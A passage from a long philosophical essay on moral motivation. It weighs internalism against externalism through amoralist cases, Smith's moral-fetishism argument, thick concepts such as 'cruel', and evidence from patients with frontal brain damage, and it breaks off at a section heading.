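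Bromwich also notices that Albert says very strange things about sofas, whereas an amoralist may say nothing strange about morality and lack only the tendency to act. Internalists then have to explain why lacking that tendency would show that she isn't making a moral judgment. Bromwich replies that they can draw on their other views. Non-cognitivists and anti-Humeans already have theories that explain why moral judgments motivate, and neither theory has to presuppose internalism.

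This reply is legitimate, but it makes internalism only as plausible as the theory behind it. The best-known argument for non-cognitivism also starts from internalism, so non-cognitivists who use their theory to defend internalism against the amoralist can't then use internalism to support their theory.

Bromwich also thinks Svavarsdóttir's argument about the burden of proof depends on her choice of example. Bromwich gives Patrick a twin sister, Patricia, who hears the same moral argument from Virginia, agrees with it, and then helps. An internalist can say that Patricia's judgment motivated her, or that a separate desire to be moral did. An externalist has to rule out that her judgment necessarily motivated her. So in this case, according to Bromwich, the externalist is the one who dismisses a reasonable hypothesis.

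The two cases aren't quite parallel. An externalist can agree that Patricia's judgment led her to help, and denies only that anyone who made the same judgment would have to be motivated. Nothing Patricia does could show whether they would. But an internalist has to rule out a description of Patrick himself. Still, Bromwich is right that examples of ordinary moral motivation deserve a place in the argument, and that externalists have to explain them. Externalists can say that people have a desire to be moral, but internalists doubt that this is a good explanation.

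### Intuitions and beliefs

Perhaps internalists and externalists are thinking about different states of mind. Kauppinen (2013), in *Intuition and Belief in Moral Motivation*, distinguishes moral beliefs from moral intuitions. He compares an intuition to a visual illusion in which two equal lines look unequal, even to someone who knows they are equal. A moral intuition is likewise how something seems to us, whatever we believe about it. For example, when we read survivors' descriptions of Hiroshima, the bombing may simply seem wrong.

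Kauppinen thinks moral intuitions consist of emotions such as anger and guilt, and that this is why they motivate us. They can even move us to act against our beliefs. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn believes he ought to turn in Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but can't bring himself to do it. On Kauppinen's reading, turning Jim in doesn't *seem* right to Huck, even though he believes it is.

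A moral belief and a motive often appear together because the same intuition produced both. But people can also form moral beliefs by reasoning or by trusting someone else's word, and then there may be no intuition to motivate them. Vera could have reached her view about inherited debt entirely by argument.

Kauppinen is only partly an externalist. He calls a moral belief "transparent" if the person who holds it has a solid grasp of the moral concepts involved, and he thinks that anyone with such a belief is either motivated to act on it or practically irrational. Other moral beliefs are "opaque", because the person has only a weak grasp of the concepts. A child can believe that a ball is spherical even if she can infer little from that. Similarly, someone with a weak grasp of "wrong" can believe that an act is wrong, perhaps relying on other people to fix what the word refers to. She isn't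 irrational if that belief doesn't motivate her. So Kauppinen allows for rational amoralists, as long as they have opaque moral beliefs and no desire to do what is right.

Vera doesn't fit this description very well. She understands moral arguments better than her neighbours do, and it is hard to see what makes her grasp of injustice weak. Kauppinen could say that she fails to connect "this is unjust" with any thought that would give a rational person a motive. But if a solid grasp of the concept requires that connection, no rational person with a solid grasp could be an amoralist, however well she argued. An externalist will want a reason to accept this requirement that doesn't depend on Vera's indifference.

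Kauppinen's claim about intuitions faces a similar difficulty. Murder might seem worse than lying even to someone with no moral feelings. Kauppinen replies that this would be a "social intuition", a sense that people who care about morality would disapprove more of murder, and not a moral intuition. This is very close to Hare's reply, applied to intuitions instead of judgments, and critics can object to it in the same way, because the person might have a strong sense that everyone around her was wrong about some case.

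Kauppinen's distinction is still useful because it explains why Huck's case and Vera's both seem possible, and it suggests why the dispute has lasted so long. People who concentrate on vivid moral experience will tend to find internalism obvious, but it will seem much less obvious to anyone thinking of moral opinions picked up from a book.

### Why unmoved moral talk sounds odd

Internalists often appeal to the oddness of what amoralists say. In one of Bromwich's examples, you persuade a friend on election day that he morally ought to vote. He agrees, then says that he is going home to bed and doesn't see why the obligation should give him any motive to vote. Most people would find this baffling. Bromwich admits that such examples are far from decisive, because externalists can explain them too.

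Their explanation is that we often convey more than our words literally mean. If someone says that Marcin ate some of the cookies, we assume he didn't eat them all. But this isn't part of what "some" means, because the speaker can add "in fact, he ate all of them" without contradiction. Philosophers call this a conversational implicature. Stephen Finlay and Caj Strandberg think moral talk conveys the speaker's attitudes in a similar way. On Strandberg's account, a woman who says she ought to give to charity literally expresses only a belief, but listeners normally infer that she has some motivation to give. People usually say such things when they are deciding what to do, or trying to influence someone else, so the inference is reasonable. It would be mistaken in Vera's case, but her statement could still be true and sincere.

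David Copp ties the implication more closely to the meaning of the words. "She is poor but honest" suggests a contrast between poverty and honesty because of the conventional meaning of "but", even though the sentence could be true if there were no such contrast. Copp likewise thinks it is semantically inappropriate to call an act wrong if one doesn't disapprove of it. So he can say that an amoralist misuses moral language but still has moral beliefs.

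Soria-Ruiz and Franzén (2023), in *Moral and Moorean Incoherencies*, use standard linguistic tests to compare these ideas. A sentence can sensibly begin "If murder is wrong but I don't disapprove of it, then..." but not "If Jakob had coffee and no one had coffee, then..." This suggests that "murder is wrong" doesn't entail that the speaker disapproves of murder. Conventional implications usually survive negation, but "Murder is not wrong" doesn't convey disapproval, which counts against Copp's version. The obvious remaining candidate is conversational implicature. If it is correct, speakers should be able to cancel the implication, as they can with the cookies.

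### "Murder is wrong but I don't disapprove of it"

Soria-Ruiz and Franzén tested this in four preregistered online experiments, published in the philosophy journal *Ergo*. Participants, all self-reported native speakers of English, read 16 sentences each and said whether each one made sense. The sentences were about murder, volunteering, eating meat, and an unspecified act called "what she did". The researchers varied the subject to keep people's moral opinions from driving the results.

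The researchers compared sentences such as "Murder is wrong but I don't disapprove of it" with "Murder is wrong but I don't think that it is wrong". The second is an example of Moore's paradox, named after the philosopher G. E. Moore, who noticed that it sounds absurd to assert something and deny believing it. They also included a version of each sentence about another person, such as "Murder is wrong but Bill doesn't disapprove of it", which ought to sound fine.

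A preliminary study, which analysed data from 49 of its 80 participants, found that Moore-paradoxical sentences are about as bad with "wrong" as with an ordinary word like "common". The table gives the other three studies' results for the first-person "disapprove" sentences. The percentages are converted from the published regression estimates and apply to a typical participant.

| Study | Words added to the sentences | Participants analysed (recruited) | Estimated chance of "makes sense" |
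|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 48 (80) | 54% |
| 2 | "under any circumstance" | 53 (100) | 18% |
| 3 | "that's my opinion" | 54 (60) | 15% |

In all three studies, people accepted the first-person sentences significantly less often than the versions about Ann or Bill, but the difference was significantly smaller for "disapprove" than for "think". So denying disapproval sounds bad, but not as bad as denying belief. The cookies sentence sounds normal, so by that comparison the implication of disapproval is harder to cancel than a typical conversational implicature.

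The researchers designed Study 3 to address Hare's inverted-commas use. Some people might accept "Murder is wrong but I don't disapprove of it" because they take the first half to report what society thinks. Adding "that's my opinion" should block this reading, and it did widen the gap between the first-person and third-person sentences (p = 0.002). In Study 2, acceptance of the first-person sentences was also low, but the gap was no wider than in Study 1. The longer wording may have made everything sound worse.

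This is some evidence that people hear moral words in Hare's way. The philosopher Jack Woods had already argued that such readings can't explain much. "Broccoli is delicious but I don't like it" sounds bad, even though we can use "delicious" to report someone else's tastes, as when we call a brand of cat food tasty because the cat eats a lot of it. Soria-Ruiz and Franzén reply that we attribute moral opinions to whole societies more readily than we attribute tastes to them. "Around here, eating pork is wrong" sounds more natural to them than "Around here, pork is delicious". That is plausible, but they offer it only as a hypothesis. Besides blocking a reading, the phrase "that's my opinion" also emphasises the speaker's personal commitment, which alone could make the denial of disapproval sound worse.

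The comparison with Moore's paradox has a weakness too. In Studies 1 to 3, the researchers excluded anyone who accepted more than half of the first-person "think" sentences or rejected more than half of the third-person ones. This filter was a check on attention, but it guaranteed a large difference between first-person and third-person "think" sentences among the remaining participants. It may therefore explain some of the gap between "think" and "disapprove." It also removed 40% of the participants in Study 1 and only 10% in Study 3, so the samples in those two studies aren't perfectly comparable.

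The word "disapprove" matters more for the dispute about amoralists. Disapproving of something can simply mean thinking it bad. In that sense, "Murder is wrong but I don't disapprove of it" is close to a contradiction, and externalists would expect people to reject it. The researchers themselves find nothing odd about "Murder is wrong, but I nevertheless plan to do it". The experiments did not include a sentence like "Murder is wrong, but I don't care", which is much closer to what Patrick says.

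## Do good people want to do what is right as such?

Smith's argument for internalism is about good people, so it doesn't depend on intuitions about Patrick or Vera. When a good person changes her mind about what is right, what she wants to do usually changes too. In *The Moral Problem*, Smith argued that externalists can explain this only by attributing to good people a motive that would be a moral defect. In 2011, Björklund and colleagues cited eleven responses to this argument.

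### The voter who changes her mind

Smith imagines a woman who has always voted for the libertarian party and thinks this is right. In an argument, a friend convinces her that it would be right to vote for the social democrats instead. If she is what Smith calls "good and strong-willed", we expect her to become motivated to vote for them.

Internalists can say that her new judgment itself brings the new motivation. Externalists have to find a desire that explains the new motivation, and her old desire to vote libertarian doesn't. A general desire to do whatever is right would explain it, because it would lead her to support whichever party she currently thinks she ought to support.

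Smith explains what is wrong with this desire using the distinction between *de re* and *de dicto* desires, which Lillehammer (1997) illustrates in *Smith on Moral Fetishism* with the sentence "I want a sloop". The speaker may want a particular boat he has seen in the harbour, perhaps without knowing that it is a sloop. His desire is then *de re*, or about the thing. Or he may want some sloop or other, in which case the description "sloop" is part of what he wants, and his desire is *de dicto*.

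Dreier's example "Kalista desires to do what is right" is ambiguous in the same way. On the *de re* reading, Kalista wants to do various things that are in fact right, such as looking after her children, whether or not she thinks of them as right. On the *de dicto* reading, she wants to do whatever is right, under that description, and she could want this without knowing what the right thing is. Carbonell (2013), in *De Dicto Desires and Morality as Fetish*, adds that the *de dicto* desire would make Kalista want to beat up homeless people if she thought that was right.

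Lillehammer points out that "right" must here mean "what she believes is right", since the voter can't have been correct both before and after she changed her mind. With that understood, Smith's argument has six steps:

1. When a good and strong-willed person changes her moral judgment, her motivation reliably changes to match.
2. If externalism is true, the new judgment can't explain this without some further feature of her motives.
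3. The only feature that could explain it is a *de dicto* desire to do what is right.
4. So if externalism is true, good people get their moral motivation from this desire.
5. But good people care directly about honesty, justice and the people they love. Caring about these only as ways of doing what is right is "a fetish or moral vice".
6. Therefore, externalism is false.

Smith supports the fifth step with an idea from Bernard Williams. A man can save only one of two people from drowning, and one of them is his wife. If he thinks "That's my wife, and in a case like this it is permissible to save one's wife", he has "one thought too many". His wife would hope the first thought was enough. Smith thinks externalists attribute a similar extra thought to good people. On their view, a good man wants to save his wife because he wants to do what is right, which Smith thinks distances him from her.

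### What "good and strong-willed" means

Some externalists question the first step. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Copp doubts that moral motivation is as regular as philosophers usually suppose. Smith replied to Copp and two other critics in 1997 with *In Defence of The Moral Problem*, which he later reprinted as a book chapter (Smith 2004). He wrote that their papers had convinced him *The Moral Problem* could have been clearer, but he questioned how serious their objections were.

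According to *Why de dicto desires are fetishistic* (Zhang 2021), Smith clarified that by "good and strong-willed" he meant someone who reliably brings her motivation into line with her moral judgments and doesn't suffer from weakness of will or anything similar. This makes the first step true by definition. But it also helps the externalist, because it fits Lillehammer's suggestion that we simply don't call people good and strong-willed unless their motives follow their judgments, and that how any particular person manages this is a question for psychology.

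The clarification also creates a problem for the fifth step. A fanatic who wants to do whatever he believes is right fits Smith's definition, but nobody expects him to care directly about honesty or other people's children. The fifth step is plausible only for people who are good in the ordinary sense, so Smith needs the first step to be true of them too. It probably is, at least roughly, but that is an observation about decent people and doesn't follow from Smith's definition.

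### Other ways to explain the change

The third step is more doubtful. The voter's friend might have convinced her by showing her that the social democrats would do more for the values she already holds, or by persuading her that those values were mistaken.

Externalists can easily explain the first case. If she has always wanted poor people to live better, and now believes that the social democrats would help them more, that *de re* desire gives her a motive to vote for the social democrats. Strandberg (2007), in *Externalism and the Content of Moral Motivation*, describes a woman who refuses to give money to beggars because she thinks they will spend it on drugs. When she stops believing this, her existing desire to help people in need motivates her to give.

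A change of values is harder to explain. In another version of Strandberg's story, the woman at first thinks that actions are right if they help people to look after themselves, and she decides that giving to beggars doesn't. Later she concludes that actions are right if they help people in need. Strandberg suggests that she may have wanted to help such people all along, without thinking that this was what made actions right. He admits that not every convert already has a suitable desire. Sometimes the experience that changes someone's moral views may also change what they want. Lillehammer's example is someone who comes to care about other people's suffering after experiencing the horrors of war.

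Copp proposes a more general explanation, that a good person might be disposed to form a direct desire to do whatever she comes to believe is right. The voter would then want to vote for the social democrats for its own sake, and not as a means of satisfying a wish to be moral. *Is De Dicto motivation manifestly a no-go?* (Bosco 2025) describes how Dreier developed this idea. Dreier also proposed that a good person has a second-order desire, a desire to want what is right.

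This second-order desire is *de dicto*, but it produces desires that don't depend on it in the way a means depends on an end. Suppose a man believes he ought to love his new stepson, wants to love him, and eventually does. The boy has no reason to complain that his stepfather loves only morality.

Smith's own explanation has a similar structure. He analyses the voter's new judgment as a belief about what she would want if fully rational, so he can say that her rationality is enough to give her a direct desire to vote for the social democrats. She doesn't need a separate desire to be coherent, because the tendency towards coherence is part of being rational. But if a tendency can produce direct concern in Smith's rational person, it is hard to see why Copp's tendency couldn't do the same in a good person. Strandberg notes that Alexander Miller also doubts whether Smith's theory avoids the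 problem Smith raises for externalists.

The two proposals still differ, because Smith thinks anyone who lacks the tendency is irrational, while Copp thinks she may just not be a very good person. We can't use the voter to decide who is right, because Smith has stipulated that she is both good and free of the relevant kinds of irrationality.

### Duty alongside love

Even if good people do sometimes need a *de dicto* desire to do what is right, most externalists deny that this would make them fetishists, because they can also care directly about other things. Copp imagines Dena, who cares about the well-being of her friends and family. If she then acquires a desire to do whatever is right and keeps all her old concerns, she seems no worse than before.

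Smith's charge of fetishism was against people who care non-derivatively about "just one thing", so it doesn't apply to Dena. But he could still appeal to changes of mind. If a man who has never cared about animals becomes convinced that their suffering matters, his existing concerns may not explain why he starts to treat them well. If he does so only because he wants to do what is right, he cares about them only derivatively.

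Svavarsdóttir thinks this is harmless if it is temporary. The desire to help may at first come from the desire to be moral and later become independent of it. She agrees that someone whose concern never became direct would not be a moral ideal.

Lillehammer thinks there is often nothing wrong with wanting to do what is right as such, even at the start. He points out that Williams's husband hasn't changed his mind about anything, so we can learn little from the example about people who have. Carbonell adds that the husband cares directly about his wife and also has a general principle, whereas Smith's fetishist has only the principle. Second thoughts can also be good. If the man could reach his wife only by driving his boat through twenty swimming children, he ought to ask whether saving her was permissible.

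In one of Lillehammer's cases, a woman who is tired of her husband meets a charming stranger at a party. She is temporarily indifferent to her husband's feelings, but she thinks an affair would be wrong, and her desire to do what is right stops her. In another, a father discovers that his son is a murderer. He believes he ought to tell the police, even though his son will be executed, and he does. The father is the more persuasive example, because we wouldn't think better of him if he had a direct desire to send his son to the gas chamber.

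Carbonell thinks it can even be to someone's credit that their desires change slowly after their moral judgment does. A painter may decide he must give up art for a more demanding moral life. If he stopped loving painting at once, we might wonder how deeply he had ever loved it. His desire to do what is right lets him act on his new judgment while his other desires adjust.

The *de dicto* desire is also useful to people who don't know what they ought to do. Carbonell imagines a voter who learns that economists who care about the poor disagree about raising the minimum wage. She has no direct desire to vote either way, but she wants to vote for whatever is right, and this leads her to find out more.

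Bosco points out that we don't usually see a fetish in similar motives outside morality, such as a desire to do whatever is prudent or healthy. A man who gives up butter on medical advice, and starts eating it again when the advice changes, seems sensible. The comparison has limits, because a wife may mind why her husband saves her, and the butter case involves no one in her position. But it counts against the idea that wanting to do whatever fits a general description is suspect in itself.

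### Does rightness deserve our concern?

Zhang defends Smith by arguing that a *de dicto* desire to do what is right is a fetish even in someone who has plenty of direct concerns. Zhang uses Wallace's definition of fetishism as investing interest and attention in things that don't merit it. A man with an erotic interest in his shoe collection has a shoe fetish, however much he cares about other things. In Zhang's view, someone who wants to do what is right as such makes a similar mistake about rightness.

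The argument is that a virtuous person's reasons for an action are the same as the reasons that make it right. If its rightness were one of her reasons, the action would be right partly because it is right, which is impossible. It is right because it saves lives, for example, and that is what deserves her concern.

This shows that rightness isn't itself one of the things that make an action right, but not that people are wrong to care about it. Whether a bridge is safe depends entirely on other facts, such as the strength of its steel, and an engineer can want a bridge to be safe before she knows which of those facts matter. Zhang could reply that the engineer wants this for the sake of the people who will cross it. But Carbonell's voter may likewise want to do what is right for the sake of whatever turns out to matter in the choice. She has to think of it as "what is right" because she doesn't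 yet know what it is.

Wallace himself used the definition to make a different complaint. He thinks that wanting to do what is right is a fitting response to moral facts, provided that those facts give us reasons to act. He objects that Svavarsdóttir makes the desire to be moral look optional, like a taste for clams. Her account leaves open that morality could be a "collective fetish". This is a gap in her account, but an externalist can fill it by accepting moral rationalism, since someone could have a reason to help without being motivated to.

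Philosophers have since also made the charge of fetishism in the debate about moral worth, which concerns when people deserve credit for doing the right thing. Lerm (2024) explains in *What is moral fetishism?* that Kant thought people deserve credit only if they act from duty, meaning because the action is right, and that many philosophers now think people should act on the features that make it right. The charge of fetishism is a popular argument against Kant's view.

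Paulina Sliwa and Zoë Johnson King defend the motive of duty. Howard's *Moral Fetishism and a Third Desire for What's Right* sets out the worry behind their position. Someone who cares only about fairness will do the right thing partly by luck, because fair actions aren't always right. For example, a fair division of disputed land could have catastrophic effects.

Howard looks for a middle position. Suppose Jules craves any burger with pineapple and hibiscus sauce, the ingredients that make something a "Big Kahuna burger". He wants that kind of burger without having a particular one in mind or thinking of it by that name. Similarly, a person might want to do actions of the right kind because of the features that make them right, without thinking of them as right. This is an appealing description of a good person's motives, and it avoids Smith's charge. But it wouldn't help externalists explain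 the voter's motivation, which Smith expects to follow her judgment even if that judgment is wrong. If she were persuaded to support the wrong party, a desire for what actually makes actions right might not lead her to vote for it.

### What would follow about amoralists?

If every step of Smith's argument were correct, externalism would be false, and some kind of amoralist would be impossible. According to Strandberg, Smith thinks the argument supports both simple internalism and his own conditional version. The conditional version would still allow for Mele's depressed woman.

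But most of the argument is about good people, and Patrick isn't one of them. Suppose Smith is right that good people don't rely on a *de dicto* desire, and that their moral judgments produce new concerns directly. An externalist can say that this responsiveness is part of what makes them good, and that Patrick lacks it. Svavarsdóttir would then be wrong about the motives of good people, but Patrick would still be possible. To rule Patrick out, Smith needs the third step, and Copp's proposal gives externalists a way to reject that step.

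Lillehammer accepts that moral beliefs can directly cause desires. "Sometimes they do and sometimes they don't", he writes, but he denies that a person is always irrational when her moral beliefs don't move her. He also finds it awkward that Smith's principle applies to bad moral judgments as well as good ones. Huckleberry Finn believes he ought to turn in Jim, so Smith would have to call him irrational if he had no motivation at all to do it. Lillehammer proposes instead that a person unmoved by her moral judgment is irrational only if she has a reason to do what she judges right. Whether Patrick is irrational would then depend on whether he has a reason to help, which we can't find out by studying how good people change their minds.

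## Can someone master words like "cruel" without sharing the values behind them?

When Patrick agrees that it would be right to help, he uses a very general moral word. Everyday moral talk relies more on specific words such as "cruel", "generous" and "rude". Some philosophers think nobody could learn to use these words correctly without understanding why people care about the things they describe. If so, an amoralist might have trouble using "cruel" correctly even if she could use "wrong" correctly.

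Bernard Williams, in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), called the ideas behind words like "cruel" thick concepts. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, Pekka Väyrynen contrasts them with thin concepts such as good, right and ought. We learn almost nothing about what Tom did if we hear only that he acted badly, but if we hear that he was selfish, we also learn that he put his own interests ahead of other people's. Williams describes thick concepts as both "world-guided" and "action-guiding". Whether an act is treachery depends on the facts, such as whether anyone betrayed a trust, and if it is, that usually gives someone a reason to act or refrain.

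### Why an outsider might get lost

R. M. Hare thought a thick word combines a description with a prescription. On this view, to call a soldier cowardly is to say that he responds to danger in a certain way and that one ought not to respond like that. If Hare was right, an amoralist could learn the description, ignore the prescription, and still identify cowards as accurately as anyone else.

McDowell argued in 1981 that this couldn't work. Slightly simplified, Väyrynen's reconstruction of the argument has three steps:

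1. Suppose a thick concept consists of an evaluation and a neutral description that fits exactly the same things as the concept. Then someone could learn what the concept applies to, including new cases, without understanding the evaluation.
2. Nobody could learn this without understanding the evaluation.
3. Therefore, thick concepts don't divide up in this way.

The argument depends mostly on its second step. A man can be cruel by whipping a horse, mocking a stammer, or saying nothing to a child who is waiting for praise. A dentist may cause more pain than any of these without being cruel. As the philosopher Margaret Little points out, we would struggle to say what the many forms of cruelty have in common without relying on our understanding of cruelty. Philosophers who think the task is impossible call cruelty "shapeless", meaning that cruel acts have no real similarity that anyone could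 identify in neutral terms. On their view, cruel acts belong together because of the way in which they are bad, so a person who couldn't see anything bad about them would have nothing to guide her when a new case came up.

In *Virtue and Reason*, McDowell (1979) also gives a more general reason to distrust neutral formulas, using an example from Wittgenstein. A pupil correctly adds 2 until he reaches 1000, then continues with 1004 and 1008 and insists he is still doing the same thing. Nothing he did before 1000 ruled this out. McDowell concludes that even in arithmetic we rely on a shared sense of what counts as carrying on in the same way. He therefore doesn't consider a moral argument inferior because it ends with "But don't you see?"

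This makes the lack of a formula for cruelty less of a problem. But a person can find it natural to continue from 1000 to 1002 without caring about numbers, so the example doesn't show that she must care about suffering to find our use of "cruel" natural. Whether she must depends on whether cruelty in particular is shapeless.

### Understanding a value without holding it

Even if McDowell's second step is correct, it requires only that a person *understand* the evaluation. Williams argues that an observer studying a foreign community can report how its members use a thick concept, predict what they will say about new cases, and take part in their discussions, all without sharing their values. But she has to grasp imaginatively why the concept matters to them. She couldn't learn it simply as an odd way of sorting neutral facts.

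The people the observer studies have an engaged grasp of the concept because they use it when they think about what to do, while her grasp is unengaged. A. W. Moore (2003), in *Williams on Ethics, Knowledge, and Reflection*, compares this distinction to the one between using a word and mentioning it. A historian can explain what a village meant by "chastity", and why its people were correct to call one woman chaste and another not, without judging anyone by that standard herself.

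For Moore, the historian can recognise the villagers' judgments as knowledge, even though she can't share that knowledge. He compares the villagers to people who knew, before 1969, that no one had ever walked on the moon. We can explain how they knew it and why they were right, but we can't truthfully make the same judgment now. Moore admits that the analogy is imperfect. We can still say that no one has walked on the moon, though it would be false. But on Williams's view, someone who has left an ethical outlook behind can no longer use its concepts in her own voice, though she can still use them when playing a part.

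An amoralist is in some ways worse placed than the historian, who presumably has moral values that help her imagine other people's. McDowell remarks in a footnote that one can appreciate a way of thinking from outside if it has "sufficient affinity" with one's own. Stocker's politician can remember caring about distant strangers. A lifelong amoralist has no such memories, but she probably hates being hurt or humiliated, which gives her some idea of why other people mind cruelty. The argument has more force against a being that had never minded anything.

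### Replies from those who separate fact and value

Simon Blackburn and others have kept Hare's idea that the description and the evaluation are separate. Elstein and Hurka (2009) also defend it and trace it back to Henry Sidgwick, G. E. Moore and other philosophers who thought a few thin concepts could express every moral judgment.

Separating a thick word's description from its evaluation doesn't require a neutral description that fits exactly the same acts as the word. Stephan Burton suggested in 1992 that "selfish" means something like "bad in a certain way because of some particular instance of putting oneself first". Putting oneself first isn't always selfish. In Väyrynen's example, you may not be selfish if you take a benefit that could have gone to two other people, but you may be if seven people would each have gained as much as you did. The description alone doesn't settle which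 cases count, so McDowell's outsider would get lost, as he says. But she would get lost because she can't tell which instances are bad, and badness is a thin concept.

If Burton is right, thick concepts give internalists no new argument. An amoralist could use "selfish" correctly as long as she could judge that some acts are bad. Internalists will deny that an unmoved person really makes such judgments, but that claim was already in dispute.

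Words like "rude" may also lack a neutral paraphrase because their application depends on context. How offensive a remark must be to count as rude varies with the setting, and Väyrynen points out that this alone would make a fixed definition hard to find. The standard for "tall" varies too, since someone tall for a jockey may be short for a basketball player, but nobody thinks we need values to understand the word. Non-cognitivists have further options. *Disentangling the thick concept argument* (2007) reconstructs McDowell's argument and concludes that it generally assumes too much about what they have to believe.

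### Words that people refuse to use

Many people reject the sexual morality behind the words "chaste" and "lewd", and they avoid these words or put them in scare quotes. They still seem to have mastered the words, since they can usually predict what a prudish neighbour would call lewd.

In 1958 Philippa Foot argued that if a remark causes offence by indicating lack of respect, it follows that the remark is rude. Calling it rude condemns it, so she thought a purely factual premise could lead to an evaluation. Critics reply that the same reasoning would take us from "This is an overt sexual display" to "This is lewd", and then to "This is bad in a way". Yet many people accept the first statement and deny the last without seeming to contradict themselves. Foot could answer that a word can apply to something even if people refuse to use it, just as a dried plum is a prune even if the person eating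 it calls it something else.

In *The Lewd, the Rude and the Nasty* (2013), Väyrynen argues that the evaluations thick words convey come from how people normally use the words and aren't part of their meaning. If so, someone could keep the concept of lewdness after giving up the values that go with it. If "cruel" works the same way, an amoralist who uses it may mislead her listeners about her attitudes, but she doesn't misunderstand the word.

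The evidence from "lewd" is weaker than it appears, though. People who reject the word usually know very well why others disapprove of lewdness, and many grew up among people who disapproved of it. They show that we can master a thick word without sharing its values, which Williams already accepts. They don't show that we could master it with no idea of its point.

People who refuse to use words like "lewd" also differ from amoralists in what they believe. A woman who won't call a dance lewd thinks there is nothing wrong with the dance. An amoralist can agree that cruelty is wrong and not care, so she has no similar reason to avoid the word "cruel".

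### Is the nurse cruel?

The rival accounts are easier to compare on a case nobody has already labelled. Rose has dementia and lives in a care home. Every morning she asks where her husband is, and a nurse who believes strongly in honesty tells her he died. Rose grieves as if hearing it for the first time, and by lunch she has forgotten. Her family approve of the nurse's honesty and have never thought of it as cruel. Vera, the clerk who argued against inherited debt without caring about the debtors, hears about it from a colleague.

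Suppose Vera had learned "cruel" as a neutral description, such as "causing suffering for pleasure or out of indifference". The nurse would not count as cruel, because she takes no pleasure in Rose's grief and is sorry about it. Vera could widen the description to "knowingly causing avoidable suffering", but this also covers a doctor who tells a patient that he is dying. She might then add "when it does the sufferer no good". But to apply that, she has to decide whether knowing the truth is good for Rose, which is no longer a neutral question.

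On Burton's kind of account, Vera can ask that question. The truth normally helps bereaved people because it lets them mourn and rearrange their lives. Rose can't remember it long enough to do either, so it hurts her without helping her. Vera concludes that the nurse's habit is bad in the way other forms of cruelty are bad. She reaches this conclusion by understanding why deception is usually wrong and why grief matters to people, without needing to feel sorry for Rose.

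For McDowell, a kind person may not reason through any of this. She sees Rose's face, and the grief strikes her as the fact that matters. She no longer sees honesty as a reason to repeat the news. She might not even think of the word "cruel", because McDowell allows that a kind person may think of her action only as "the thing to do". If the nurse disagreed, the kind person could describe the scene again, or point out that Rose will have to hear the same news tomorrow. Such arguments can change how the nurse sees the situation, though they don't compel agreement as a mathematical proof would.

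Vera and the kind woman agree about the nurse and could give the same reasons. But when Rose asks about her husband, the kind woman gently changes the subject, while Vera tells her the truth because it is quicker.

### Has Vera seen everything?

McDowell would say that someone who doesn't share the values behind such a word hasn't mastered it. He thinks kindness is a kind of perceptual capacity, a reliable sensitivity to what a situation requires. A kind person comforts a friend because the friend needs it. If she also needed an outside incentive, such as a good reputation, her action wouldn't show kindness. So, he argues, what she perceives must be her entire reason for acting.

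If someone else could perceive exactly what the kind person perceives and do nothing, the kind person's perception alone would not explain why she acts. McDowell therefore denies that the other person's perception could be exactly the same. Following Aristotle, he suggests that a person who fails to act may see what is required "in a way", but that a competing desire has clouded her view.

He admits, at least for the sake of argument, that someone could know that a friend is in trouble and open to being comforted, and still not be motivated. But he thinks nobody could see this as the *salient* fact and remain unmoved. For a kind woman who misses a party to comfort her friend, the friend's distress silences the party's attractions rather than outweighing them, so they no longer count as a reason to go.

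A Humean will reply that seeing the distress as salient is just knowing about it and also wanting to help. McDowell answers that ordinary concern for one's friends doesn't explain why this fact rather than another stands out on this occasion. To explain that, we need the woman's whole conception of how to live. Because nobody could write this conception down as a set of rules, we can understand it only through the way she sees particular situations, so we can't treat it as something separate that is added to a neutral perception.

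McDowell may be right that we can't specify the desire separately, but it doesn't follow that nobody could have the perception without the desire. A music teacher who has lost all love of music may still hear exactly what is wrong with a pupil's phrasing, although she couldn't give a rule for it. Mele's depressed woman also poses a problem for McDowell, because she might insist that she sees her obligation as clearly as ever. He considers whether some states of mind stop a clear perception from having its usual effect, but he prefers to say that they prevent the clear perception. For depression, the view he rejects seems at least as plausible.

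McDowell's claim is also about how virtuous people see things, and people can make moral judgments without seeing things that way. Someone can correctly judge that she ought to stay with her friend while still longing to go to the party. So his argument doesn't establish that every moral judgment motivates. He also doesn't think that an amoralist must be irrational, whereas Smith's conditional internalism implies that she must be.

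If McDowell is right, Vera is missing something about Rose, which is how her grief looks to someone for whom it settles what to do. Williams's account leads to a different limit. If Vera doesn't share the outlook that gives "cruel" its point, she can't call the nurse cruel in her own voice, but she can recognise that someone who does is speaking the truth. She can therefore do more than make Hare's inverted-commas judgments, because she can see that the family's concept of cruelty applies to the nurse even though they don't call the nurse cruel.

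Whether even this limit applies to Vera depends on what it takes to share an outlook. Unlike the historian, who doesn't judge anyone by the standard of chastity, Vera thinks that cruelty is bad and that the nurse should stop. If sharing the outlook also requires some motivation, she doesn't share it, but externalists will ask why they should accept that requirement. They can agree with McDowell that kind people know something about grief that Vera doesn't. She could still be right about the nurse and mean what she says.

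## What do psychopathy and frontal brain damage show about moral motivation?

Patrick and Vera are fictional, but some philosophers think real people resemble them, usually citing psychopaths or patients with damage to the lower part of the frontal lobes. Whether these people are amoralists depends on both their moral judgments and their motivation, but researchers have studied their judgments much more closely.

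### A patient who knew better

Tumours, strokes and head injuries can damage the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead with a role in emotion and decision-making. People with this damage ("VM damage") often keep their memory and intelligence but become tactless, unreliable and bad at running their lives. Neurologists have called the result "acquired sociopathy".

In 1985 Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described a patient known as EVR, an accountant who had a brain tumour removed in his mid-thirties. Afterwards he still did extremely well on intelligence tests, but he couldn't keep a job, went bankrupt and got divorced twice. When Jeffrey Saver and Damasio tested his social knowledge in 1991, EVR could suggest ways of handling awkward situations and predict how people would react. He also reasoned well about moral dilemmas devised by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg,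 such as whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife. Kohlberg's method scores people on the reasons they give, whichever answer they choose.

Damasio and two colleagues had meanwhile measured skin conductance in five patients with VM damage. Skin conductance rises when people sweat slightly, as they do when something affects them emotionally. The patients' skin conductance responses were normal for simple stimuli such as loud noises but abnormally weak for emotionally charged pictures.

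Roskies, in *Are ethical judgments intrinsically motivational?* (2003), used these findings against internalism. She argued that patients with VM damage judge much as other people do but aren't motivated by their judgments. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral psychology, empirical work in* (2012) agrees that these patients would be counterexamples to simple internalism if she describes their state of mind correctly. Critics have questioned both whether the patients judge as other people do and whether their judgments fail to motivate them.

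### Do the patients believe what they say?

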